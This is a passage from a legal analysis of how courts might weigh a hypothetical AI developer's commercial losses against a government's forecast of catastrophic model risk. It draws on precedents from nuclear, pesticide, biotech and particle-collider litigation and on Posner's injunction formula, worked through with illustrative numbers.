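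The Department's lawyers could still use much of the April order. They would describe Developer A's losses as financial and limited to one company, and quote any cheerful statement by its chief executive. They would also ask the judges to decide on the balance of harms alone. If the judges agreed, a frightening enough forecast could defeat Developer A's request before anyone considered whether the finding was lawful. Developer A's best reply is that the D.C. Circuit was weighing an actual military conflict and an existing supply relationship, while the Department has only a prediction. Developer A should also ask for a fast schedule in case its request is denied, as Anthropic did.

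Lin's findings on retaliation would help only a developer with similar evidence, which is uncommon because most agencies do not express anger on social media before they write their reasons. But AI companies often criticise government policy, and a finding issued the day after such criticism would also raise suspicion of retaliation.

Lin's reasoning on fair procedure is more widely useful. She relied on an August 2026 D.C. Circuit decision, which held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. An agency can skip that step only if it shows a specific need for speed. Developer A could use this rule if the Department had given it no warning.

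But the argument has limits, because in *Hesai* the judges left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, and five weeks later the majority in Anthropic's case upheld an immediate exclusion on grounds of urgency. The Department could also claim urgency more credibly than the Pentagon did, particularly if the developer might publish the model's weights once warned.

The government's own behaviour could also help Developer A. Lin doubted that the Pentagon really feared sabotage, because it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and continued negotiating with Anthropic. The Department would likewise find it hard to claim an emergency if it gave Developer A six months to comply.

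However, the government could use a model itself without contradicting a finding that the model is dangerous, because an agency that trusts its own staff with a powerful hacking tool can reasonably want to keep it from everyone else. Lin asked why officials wanted to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model if they considered the company a threat. That is a good question when the company is accused of being a saboteur, but it would be a weak objection to a finding about what Mythos can do.

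The judges' remarks at the D.C. Circuit's May argument could matter more to AI developers than the court's April order. Katsas and Rao both stressed that nobody can fully predict what a model will do, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every advanced model is unpredictable in this way, so if unpredictability alone could support a finding, an agency could restrict almost any model without showing that the model had crossed a threshold. Developer A should argue that a statute about a specified capability requires evidence of that capability, such as test results.

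## How courts have treated very large but unlikely harms

The Commerce Department will probably tell the judge that even a small chance of disaster outweighs Developer A's losses. Neither court in the Anthropic cases had to answer that argument. Judges have faced versions of it since 1970, in disputes about a hydrogen bomb article, farm chemicals, a nuclear explosion, a reactor, engineered bacteria and a particle collider. The government warned of the danger in three of the seven disputes below. In the other four, outsiders did, and the federal government wanted to go ahead or opposed the lawsuit.

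### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day. Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

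The government had to overcome the presumption that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional, and the magazine argued that all the information was already public. The evidence consisted of sworn statements from experts who disagreed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped design the first atomic bombs, said the article described ideas that had never appeared in public. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided it would only add more opinions.

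Warren never estimated the chance of a disaster, and he described the danger in modest terms. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country needs a large industry and many skilled people to build a hydrogen bomb, but that it might save a medium-sized country some time. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American one. He also noted that physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic idea about chain reactions for about a year. For a catastrophe to follow, some country would have to learn something new from the article, build the weapon and use it.

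The judge ruled for the government because of the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe free speech, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren compared the worst outcomes without considering how likely each one was. The loss of free speech was certain, while annihilation depended on a long chain of events. A judge who consistently reasoned this way could suppress almost anything with a remote connection to nuclear war. Warren also had narrower grounds. The Atomic Energy Act let the government seek an injunction against disclosing bomb designs, and he thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

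The injunction lasted about six months. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers published the secret information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in a one-word decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning, so it is weak precedent.

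How the case ended matters for any order against publishing a model's weights, because such an order works only until someone else releases an equivalent model. The government's best reply is Warren's point that delay is valuable when the danger is mass destruction, even if other countries will eventually catch up.

### Emergency bans on farm chemicals

A company must register a pesticide with the government before selling it in the United States, and officials can suspend the registration in an emergency without a hearing. This emergency power is the closest one in these cases to a capability determination that takes effect immediately.

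In 1969 a man in Alamogordo, New Mexico, fed his hogs waste grain treated with a mercury fungicide. His family ate one of the hogs, and three children suffered permanent injuries. A national television programme covered the story on 17 February 1970. The next day the Department of Agriculture suspended Panogen, a mercury seed treatment that farmers had used for about 20 years, to prevent "an imminent hazard to the public".

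In *Nor-Am Agricultural Products, Inc. v. Hardin* (1970), the manufacturer and the distributor of Panogen sued, and a district judge blocked its suspension. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, considered the case twice. In July a panel upheld the injunction by two votes to one. The evidence of a wider danger was thin. Harry Hays, the official responsible, admitted that nobody had tested whether the poison in New Mexico was Panogen. When the company asked about incidents in other states, his staff said that Panogen had not been involved in one in Oregon, and they had only a newspaper clipping about one in California.

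In November the full court reversed the panel and dissolved the injunction, without expressing a view on the danger. Judge Walter Cummings wrote that the companies first had to use the fast agency hearing Congress had provided. He added that when public safety requires the emergency removal of a product, even losses a company can never recover are an expense of the litigation. The Department could quote this against Developer A, whose claim of irreparable harm depends on the government's immunity from damages.

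Judge Wilbur Pell, who had written the panel's opinion, dissented. He argued that possible misuse does not make a product an imminent hazard unless the misuse is frequent or reasonably likely, since most barns and kitchens contain something that could badly hurt a person if misused. He also thought the Department should have considered what farmers would lose. Developer A could make Pell's argument about misuse for a model that only a determined criminal could turn into a weapon. But Panogen had been on sale for two decades, and Pell accepted that officials need emergency powers over a new product that turns out to injure people.

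On 28 February 1979, just before the spring spraying season, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the main uses of two weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex, because it thought they might cause miscarriages. By then the statute let companies challenge an emergency suspension in a district court immediately. Dow Chemical and 20 other plaintiffs did so in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

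Both products contained traces of a dioxin that harmed the young of laboratory animals at very low doses. The new evidence was a study of a forested part of Oregon, where nine women had blamed spraying for their miscarriages. Ten reviewers had found no proof of a link in those women's cases, so EPA commissioned a larger study from Colorado State University. The researchers compared six years of hospital records from the forest area, eastern Oregon and a nearby city. The forest area had a higher miscarriage rate, which peaked in June and rose two or three months after heavy spraying. The researchers warned that a correlation does not necessarily show a cause.

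Dow's experts attacked almost every part of the study. The researchers had counted only women who went to hospital, and doctors in the two areas might have sent patients there at different rates. One bad month, June 1976, might explain the result. An industrial accident at Seveso, Italy, had exposed people to large amounts of the same dioxin without an obvious jump in miscarriages. EPA had no human study of Silvex and relied on its chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T.

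The statute did not define "emergency", so Judge James Harvey had to decide what counted as one. He compared it to the grounds for a temporary restraining order, and asked whether there was "a substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the three or four months an agency hearing would take. He considered how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, how the public would benefit from using the products in those months, and how much EPA knew when it acted.

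But Harvey asked only whether EPA had made a clear error of judgment, rather than answering those questions afresh. He thought Dow would have to show that the agency's conclusions had no foundation at all. Dow could not show that, so he refused the stay, though "with great reluctance", and said he would not have ordered the ban himself on that evidence.

This decision is one of the government's best precedents, but the uncertainty there was about whether the weedkiller caused miscarriages at all. If it did, spraying would probably hurt people within weeks. A rare catastrophe is harder to fit into Harvey's test, because a 1% chance of disaster is not obviously a "substantial likelihood" of harm. Harvey also focused on harm during the months the hearing would take, which helps Developer A. If the Department estimates a 3% annual chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the year, the chance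 during a four-month review is about 1%.

The pesticide statute also makes the agency's task easier than an AI statute might. Once EPA presents evidence of a hazard, the company has to prove that the product is safe, according to *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of a ruling on two insecticides. The U.S. Department of Justice has since cited Harvey's decision on how EPA weighs an emergency. EPA still issues emergency suspensions. Its *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) suspended every product containing the weedkiller DCPA, mainly because of a risk to thyroid hormones.

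### Two nuclear tests that went ahead

In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a warhead, code-named Cannikin, about 6,000 feet beneath Amchitka Island in Alaska. It would be the largest underground explosion yet. Conservation groups feared it might trigger a great earthquake or a tsunami, or leak radioactive water into the sea. They sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects but does not forbid harmful ones.

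The Commission's published study predicted no significant effect from the shaking. Other officials had privately been less confident. Russell Train, who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, wrote in a secret memo that nobody could yet calculate the probability of a tsunami. He also thought the blast might be strong enough to set off a great earthquake. The Commission thought contaminated groundwater would most probably take a thousand years or more to reach the sea, while Train suggested in his memo that it might get there within ten.

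The plaintiffs received the most important documents only days before the test. A district judge had halted their requests for evidence in August, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1971) wrote that this may be why they lost the case.

On 3 November 1971, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to stop an underground nuclear test in *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg*. They seriously doubted that the Atomic Energy Commission's study was lawful, but they had only hurriedly reviewed several hundred technical pages and were "in no position to calculate the dangers". The government said that a halt could delay a new missile-defence system by at least a year, waste $118 million and jeopardise arms talks. The judges gave more weight to the claims about security and foreign policy than to the money, though they admitted that they could not assess those claims either.

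So the court faced two dangers that it could not measure, and it allowed the test. The plaintiffs had little evidence, partly because the government had spent months resisting its release. One defence of the decision is that the party asking for an injunction has to prove its case, but under that rule an agency could benefit from keeping its test results on an AI model secret until the hearing.

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Schlesinger* (1971). The justices heard argument at 9.30 on Saturday 6 November, the day of the test, and refused an injunction in an order, reproduced on FindLaw, that gives no reasons. Justice William O. Douglas would have stopped the test to give the Court time to study the case, and he listed what he saw as obvious defects in the Commission's study. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall would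 have granted a short restraining order. The Commission exploded the bomb that day, and no great earthquake or tsunami followed. This does not prove the plaintiffs wrong, because a harm with a 1% chance of happening would not happen 99 times in 100.

The dispute over the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island looks similar but is less relevant to catastrophic harm. In June 1985 a licensing board authorised tests at up to 5% of full power, and Suffolk County asked for a stay. The county and Governor Mario Cuomo objected that Shoreham had no emergency evacuation plan and might never get a full licence. They argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to study that possibility before anyone started the reactor. Their main complaint was therefore that the tests would contaminate a plant that might never operate, rather than that they might cause a meltdown.

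In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985), the D.C. Circuit refused to stay low-power tests at the Shoreham nuclear plant, which Suffolk County had opposed. Lawyers now cite the decision mostly for its sliding scale, under which a stronger showing of harm can make up for a weaker case on the merits, and the reverse. In 1987, after the tests had taken place, the court held that the environmental claim was moot because there was nothing left to decide. The plant never opened commercially.

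### The engineered bacteria

In 1983 two scientists at the University of California, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, got permission from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to put genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Some natural bacteria cause frost to form on crops, and the scientists hoped to replace them with bacteria that did not. No one had deliberately released an engineered organism into the open environment before. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). A week before the planned start, a district judge blocked the experiment and all other NIH approvals of such releases.

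In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (D.C. Cir. 1985), Judge J. Skelly Wright upheld the ban on this experiment, quoting a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk". The plaintiffs had not shown that damage was likely, but Wright objected to how little thought NIH had given to the possibility.

In 1976 the agency had warned that a dangerous organism might spread, multiply and be impossible to call back. Yet the minutes of its advisory committee covered that danger in one sentence, copied almost word for word from the scientists' application. It said that some bacteria might travel but few would survive. The committee had first backed the experiment by seven votes to five, then unanimously after the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one. This did not persuade Wright, because nobody had asked what the surviving bacteria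 might do.

Wright held that going ahead without a proper study would itself be an irreparable injury, so he did not have to estimate the probability of a disaster. He kept the relief narrow by lifting the ban on other releases because it was too broad at that stage.

The ban led to more study but did not end the research. In July 1985 the company Advanced Genetic Sciences asked the EPA for permission to test similar bacteria. The EPA consulted other agencies and outside scientists, and concluded that a small test would be safe because the altered bacteria would have no advantage over natural ones. One of the groups sued again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, but this time the judge found the permit lawful (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, 1986, as reported in the Environmental Law Reporter).

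Wright's shortcut would be harder to take today because *Winter* requires likely harm, and in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court refused to presume that a NEPA violation justifies an injunction. His way of reading the record is still useful. A safety group could use it against an agency that cleared a model after one sentence of analysis, and Developer A could use it if the Department had copied its main conclusion from someone else's test report.

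### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, a European physics laboratory, had built the machine under the French-Swiss border to smash subatomic particles together. The plaintiffs said the collisions might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or set off one of two runaway reactions that would convert the planet's matter into something else. They acknowledged that other scientists had competing theories. The government submitted a CERN group's safety review, which found no basis for concern.

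In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September without deciding who was right about the physics. The plaintiffs relied on NEPA, which covers only major federal actions. The United States had contributed $531 million of a construction cost of $5.84 billion, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. By then the collider had already started up and broken down after nine days, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?*

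Wagner appealed and lost in 2010. The Ninth Circuit held that he had no right to sue because he had shown no "credible threat of harm", only "potential adverse consequences". The judges also pointed out that an order against the US government would not stop CERN. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) includes the full opinion.

No court was likely to reach the scientific question, so Johnson (2009), a law professor, considered how one might in *The Black Hole Case*. He called the lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider the world's most extreme application for a preliminary injunction. He argued that the ordinary comparison of harms becomes hard to apply when one of them is the end of the planet, and that the judge cannot find a neutral expert because every physicist either wants a career in the field or is afraid of the collider.

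Johnson argued that a judge who cannot evaluate the physics can still evaluate the people who vouch for it. She can examine whether the underlying theory might be defective and whether the scientists might have made mistakes, been credulous or neglectful, or been affected by bias or outside influence. He expected such cases to come up again, and he listed artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might produce one.

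A judge could carry out these checks, which are close to what Wright did with the minutes of the NIH committee. In an AI case she could apply them to both sides, since the developer's testers have money at stake and the government's may be under political pressure. But a team's bias or care does not determine whether its findings are correct, and the checks do not establish how much doubt is enough to stop a project.

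### Size, probability or the government's position

| Dispute | Who warned | Interim result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panogen, 1970 | Government | Ban remained in force | The companies had to use the agency's hearing first |
| Cannikin, 1971 | Conservation groups | Test went ahead | Security claims outweighed a danger the court could not calculate |
| Bomb article, 1979 | Government | Article blocked | Annihilation would be worse than censorship |
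| 2,4,5-T, 1979 | Government | Ban remained in force | EPA had made no clear error |
| Shoreham, 1985 | State and county | Test went ahead | The opponents did not meet the stay test |
| Engineered bacteria, 1985 | Environmental groups | One experiment blocked, others allowed | NIH had not studied a known risk |
| Collider, 2008 | Two individuals | Case dismissed | The US government did not control the machine |

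The size of the feared harm does not explain the results. The plaintiffs who warned of the largest harm, the destruction of the Earth, did not get a ruling on their evidence. EPA, however, used a disputed study of miscarriages in one part of Oregon to keep its ban in force.

The probability of harm explains slightly more of the rulings. Wagner lost partly because the judges thought his fear was speculative, and Harvey's test for an emergency required a substantial likelihood of harm. But none of the judges gave a numerical estimate of the danger. Warren granted an injunction even though the harm depended on a remote chain of events, and Wright granted one without requiring proof that harm was likely.

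The outcomes match the government's position most closely, since the government got the interim result it wanted in six of the seven disputes. The exception, the bacteria case, is a weak one because federal officials said they were not appealing the ban on the Berkeley experiment, and only the university fully defended the experiment. A simpler rule, that whoever asks a court for urgent relief usually loses, fits five of the seven disputes, but not those over the bomb article and the bacteria.

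Seven cases are too few to choose between these explanations. If the government had a 70% chance of winning each such dispute with no special treatment for catastrophic risks, it would still win at least six out of seven about a third of the time.

These cases are not a random sample either, because they are the ones lawyers and scholars remember, often for their extreme facts. When the government warns of a danger and the company gives in, no court rules. The two pesticide disputes are included because officials acted first and held hearings later, although neither involved a possible catastrophe. All the interim rulings came before *Winter* and *Nken*, so a judge today would have to apply a stricter test to the same facts.

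The comparison between government and private warnings is also flawed because the two relied on different kinds of law. The government relied on statutes that Congress wrote to stop the danger in question, while all four outside challenges relied on NEPA, which only requires a study. Challengers who feared an earthquake or a black hole therefore had to argue about the required study, and might have done better under a law that let them argue about the danger itself.

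The burden of proof also favours an official who gives the warning. Wagner had to show a credible threat before a court would hear him, whereas EPA could issue its order and Dow then had to show that it was baseless. A judge might therefore uphold the Commerce Department's order against Developer A because of a danger that she would call too speculative if a safety group sued over the same model.

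## Weighing a likely commercial loss against an unlikely catastrophe

No judge in the older cases about catastrophic dangers said how likely a disaster must be to outweigh the other side's loss. A formula from a 1986 dispute over surgical staplers offers a way to calculate that probability. The formula isn't binding law and omits much that matters for AI, but it shows which facts Developer A and the Commerce Department would have to argue over.

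### Posner's formula

Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, dropped its exclusive US distributor, American Hospital Supply, and announced this to dealers. The distributor was holding between $10 million and $30 million of unsold staplers. It sued for breach of contract and won a preliminary injunction. A divided Seventh Circuit upheld the injunction in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, in an opinion by Posner (1986).

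A judge who has to rule in a hurry on half the evidence will sometimes be wrong, so Posner thought she should pick the ruling whose mistakes would cost less. She might refuse relief to a party that later wins, or grant it to one that later loses. Multiplying the cost of each mistake by its probability gives the rule that she should grant relief only if

P × Hm > (1 − P) × Ho

P is the movant's chance of winning the case. Hm is the irreparable harm the movant suffers if the judge wrongly refuses relief, and Ho is the irreparable harm the opponent suffers if she wrongly grants it. Harm to outsiders is added to Hm if it comes from wrongly refusing relief, and to Ho if it comes from wrongly granting it. If the two harms are equal, the movant needs a better than 50% chance of winning the case to get relief.

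Posner called this a distillation of the usual test, "not offered as a new legal standard". Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, asked why anyone should bother with it if it wasn't new. He noted that the majority never put a number on any of its variables, and he expected lawyers to "dust off their calculators". Within months, a judge concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* treated the formula as a passing remark and noted that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, argued that the approach undermines principled decision-making. Even so, Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, calls the formula remarkably influential.

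### Developer A's numbers

Suppose Developer A has a 40% chance of winning and would lose $2 billion that it could never recover. The left side of the formula is 0.4 × $2 billion, or $800 million.

The Department replies that a stay could lead to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. If the stay raises the probability of that catastrophe by q, the right side is 0.6 × q × $10 trillion, or q × $6 trillion. The two sides are equal when q is $800 million divided by $6 trillion, or 1 in 7,500. If q is higher than that, the judge should refuse the stay.

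If the worst outcome cost only $1 billion, the right side could not exceed $600 million even if the harm were certain, so no probability of harm would tip the balance against Developer A. This result is uncomfortable because California's frontier AI law treats damage of more than $1 billion as catastrophic.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change from the starting case | Added probability that tips the balance |
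|---|---|
| None | 1 in 7,500 |
| Chance of winning falls to 20% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance of winning rises to 80% | 1 in 1,250 |
| Developer's loss falls to $200 million | 1 in 75,000 |
| Developer's loss rises to $4 billion | 1 in 3,750 |
| Catastrophe would cost $1 trillion | 1 in 750 |
| Catastrophe would cost $100 billion | 1 in 75 |
| Catastrophe would cost $1 billion | None |

Two lawyers might put Developer A's chance of winning at 20% and 80%, which changes the answer by a factor of 16. Two experts could easily differ by a factor of a thousand about the chance of a catastrophe, and by another factor of a thousand about how much harm it would cause. In practice, the forecast would affect the result far more than the legal arguments would.

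The relevant forecast is also how much the stay adds to the probability of catastrophe during the months it lasts. If four other companies already run models of similar ability, stopping Developer A removes only part of the danger. The Department will want to discuss the total risk from such models over many years, while Developer A will want to discuss the risk from one model over one summer. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, warns that the way people frame a question of risk can shield an experiment from challenge, and both sides in an AI case could try to frame the risk to their advantage.

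The critics are right that nobody can fill in these numbers precisely. The remedies scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes, argued that the variables are not single numbers even in theory, because each stands for a range of possible developments. But a judge can use the tipping point without a precise probability. If every credible witness puts the added risk above 1 in 1,000, or every one puts it below 1 in a million, the rest of the calculation hardly matters. If the estimates fall on both sides of 1 in 7,500, she knows that she can't decide the case with the formula.

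The formula also assumes that the court uses a sliding scale. A court that requires likely success would deny Developer A relief without weighing the harms, because Developer A has only a 40% chance of winning.

### An unlawful order about a dangerous model

P measures the chance that the order is unlawful, not the chance that the model is safe. In the stapler case the difference hardly mattered. If the distributor was right about the contract, Hospital Products had no right to drop it, and keeping it on imposed only what Bray describes as the cost of following the law. The formula therefore counts the opponent's harm only in the cases where the opponent turns out to be right.

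A catastrophe would hurt people outside the lawsuit no matter who wins it. If the Department failed to give a required notice, its order is unlawful, but the model is just as dangerous. So there is no good reason to multiply the harm from a catastrophe by 0.6, and counting it in full lowers the tipping point from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 12,500.

The reason the order may be unlawful matters more. If Developer A's best argument is that the Department's tests were flawed, the same evidence raises the company's chance of winning and lowers the estimate of danger. If the argument is about the missing notice, the chance of winning might be 90%, and the original formula would then allow an added risk of up to 1 in 556, even though the estimate of danger hasn't changed. A judge should therefore estimate the danger separately from the company's chance of winning.

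A serious objection to this is that a court gives the agency a power Congress withheld if it leaves an unlawful order in force because the order might be useful. The Supreme Court took roughly that position in January 2022, when it suspended the vaccination rule for large employers. *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (2023) recounts that the challengers predicted billions of dollars in unrecoverable costs and hundreds of thousands of resignations, while the government predicted that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives. At $10 million a life, a round number in the range federal agencies use, 6,500 lives come to $65 billion. The majority did not make this comparison, writing that "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs."

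That sentence is one of the best Developer A could quote, but the majority thought the agency probably had no power to make such a rule. An agency that explained its order poorly or forgot a notice could lawfully issue the same order again a month later, so setting the order aside in the meantime does less to protect Congress's choices. It seems reasonable to give the forecast of danger more weight when the agency can fix its error, though no court is known to have made that distinction in an AI case.

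### What each side has to prove

Courts, unlike the formula, treat the two harms differently. Developer A has to prove that its loss is likely. If it can document only $500 million of the $2 billion, the tipping point drops to 1 in 30,000. The Department may be able to rely on a senior official's prediction, as the Navy did in the sonar case. Under *Winter*, a 1-in-7,500 chance of harm to Developer A would be too small to support its motion, but the same chance of harm on the Department's side could decide the motion.

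The usual defence of this asymmetry, that nobody has yet proved a violation, is weaker when the government has already acted without a hearing and the company is asking to return to its position before that action.

If the Department loses and asks for a stay on appeal, it carries the burden instead, and a 1-in-7,500 chance of harm is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. The government would then argue that any interference with the executive is irreparable harm, an argument the Supreme Court accepted in the election case. Without that argument, the same evidence could defeat whichever side had to ask the court for relief.

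A judge can reduce the gap without reversing the burden. She can require the Department to give a range for the risk under oath, to explain how the harm would occur in the months at issue, and to say how much of the risk comes from this one model. If the details are secret, she can read them privately.

The judge should also ask whether the Department's estimate of the danger already includes a margin for safety. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives several reasons for taking special precautions against worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the value of avoiding a small chance of an enormous loss, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits much later. The paper also relies on the difference between risks that people can quantify and those they can't. These are good reasons for a regulator to be careful, but if the Department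 has already raised its estimate to be cautious, a judge who raises it again counts the same caution twice.

### Very small chances of very large losses

Posner later applied this kind of arithmetic to catastrophic risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which used cost-benefit analysis to assess asteroid impacts, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) examined that method critically.

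Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion when he weighed the costs and benefits of a particle collider in New York. He multiplied $50,000 per life by six billion people, then doubled the result to account for future generations. Workers' pay for dangerous jobs implies a value closer to $5 million per life, but he thought people would pay disproportionately little to avoid very tiny risks. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster each year for ten years, which gave an expected loss of $500 million after discounting. He based the expected benefit on a yearly figure he admitted to having plucked "out of the air". That benefit exceeded the construction and running costs by $400 million, so the collider had a net expected loss of $100 million.

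If the annual chance were 1 in 20 million instead, a difference nobody could detect, the expected loss would halve and the collider would have a net benefit of $150 million.

An AI case would have the same problem. If the catastrophe is valued at $600 trillion, Developer A's tipping point falls to 1 in 450,000, and no test of a model can show whether the risk is above or below that. If a witness calls extinction an infinite loss, any probability above zero outweighs any commercial interest, and the outcome depends on whether an expert says "no risk" or "almost no risk". Developer A could respond by claiming a 1-in-450,000 chance that its model prevents an equally terrible disaster. The two huge numbers would then cancel out, and the judge would have to decide on the ordinary evidence.

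One court refused to give a deadly risk less weight because it was unlikely. In *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), a railway in the mountains of Kentucky wanted to stop a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up the ground. The trial judge thought the ground might well slip, but that a slide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The Sixth Circuit reversed, writing, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

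Taken literally, that would stop the trains as well as the mine. The case makes more sense as a decision about evidence. Everyone understood how a hillside could fall on a railway line, and only the timing was unlikely. By contrast, every step is uncertain in a prediction that a model will speed up research, that the research will produce a much more capable system, and that the system will then escape control.

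Probabilities may be the wrong tool here. *‘We simply do not know’* covers cases where people can describe a bad outcome but cannot say how likely it is, and notes that some people count AI among these cases. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI nobody can even list the relevant events. In such conditions, when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, Lawfare recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

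A legislature could sensibly adopt that rule, but a judge who used it to decide on a stay would have to ignore both Developer A's loss and its chance of winning the case. The Department would then win whenever it could describe a bad enough outcome. The rule also still depends on probability, because someone has to decide which risks are "nontrivial."

A minimum evidence requirement would work better. The judge would give the catastrophe no weight until the Department had some evidence for each step: that the model has the ability, that it could lead to the harm before the case ends, and that the company's safeguards would probably not prevent it. This is a suggestion, not existing doctrine, and it would sometimes leave a real danger unchecked because nobody had evidence of it in time.

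### What waiting costs the public

Refusing a stay can also hurt outsiders, such as hospitals and security teams that were about to use the model. Posner would add those losses to Hm. If they came to $1 billion, the tipping point would rise from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 5,000. Because companies tend to believe the public needs their products, Developer A should have to prove these losses as carefully as its own.

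Keeping Developer A off the market may increase the danger if customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards. And if a rival is about to release an equally capable model anyway, a stay adds less risk than the Department says. Both arguments need evidence about an actual rival, because a general appeal to the race with China could be made in any case.

Douglas Lichtman proposed in *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) that courts should also consider the irreversible gains a mistaken ruling gives one side. This fits AI research unusually well. If Developer A uses the model for six months under a stay and then loses the case, it still has whatever its researchers discovered. If the judge wrongly refuses the stay, Developer A's rivals keep the lead they gained.

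So there are permanent losses on both sides. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) makes this point about climate policy, where a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants and take on a different permanent risk. Sunstein compares precaution to buying an option, because it can be worth paying now to be able to decide later with more information. He also insists that the harm be serious as well as irreversible, since some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are minor.

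On that reasoning, making Developer A wait 60 days is worthwhile if new test results will arrive in that time. If nobody is running tests, the delay achieves very little. *Radical Optionality* also acknowledges the appeal of precaution against AI risks that may be irreversible, but gives equal weight to the problems with a precautionary approach.

### Which status quo

Lawyers often say that interim relief should preserve the status quo, commonly meaning the last state of affairs that neither side disputed. Developer A's staff were already using the model when the order arrived, so letting them continue preserves the status quo, but releasing the model to customers for the first time would change the status quo.

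After a release, if customers have relied on the model for three months, an order to withdraw it would change the status quo rather than preserve it. If the company has published the weights, no order can restore the situation that existed before the release.

If the court rules after Developer A has obeyed the order for five months, the Department will say that compliance is now the status quo. *Nken* helps the company, because Roberts described a stay as a return to the state of affairs before the government's order. But before the order, Developer A was legally free to release the model and had not done so. A lawyer can call either the company's freedom to release the model or the fact that it was unreleased the status quo.

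A better question, from Bray, is what choices the court will still have at the end of the case. If a company is about to disclose a trade secret and the judge does nothing, she can't usefully forbid the disclosure a year later. Publishing model weights is very similar, because a stay that allowed it would make a later ruling for the Department useless, whereas a company that has to wait can still publish if it wins. Internal use is a harder case, because the company can't recover research time lost to waiting, and the court can't take back what the company learns by using the model.

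Bray would also give the merits less weight at this stage, since early predictions about them are often wrong and judges tend to stick to those predictions. He would use the merits mainly to screen out requests that raise no serious legal question. That would help Developer A, with its 40% chance on the merits, but it would make the decision depend even more on the forecasts of harm.

### Partial and conditional relief

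A judge doesn't have to accept or reject Developer A's whole request. She can apply the formula to each thing the company wants to do. The figures below are invented, and keep the 40% chance of winning and the $10 trillion catastrophe:

| Permission | Loss avoided | Added risk | P × Hm | (1 − P) × Ho | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fix software bugs with it, and the company logs all use | $500 million | 1 in 50,000 | $200 million | $120 million | Allow |
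| 50 vetted customers use it under supervision | $700 million | 1 in 20,000 | $280 million | $300 million | Refuse, narrowly |
| Open sale and unrestricted research | $800 million | About 1 in 3,800 | $320 million | $1.58 billion | Refuse |

The three permissions would fail badly if weighed together, at $800 million against $2 billion. The first passes on its own, and the second might pass with a shorter customer list.

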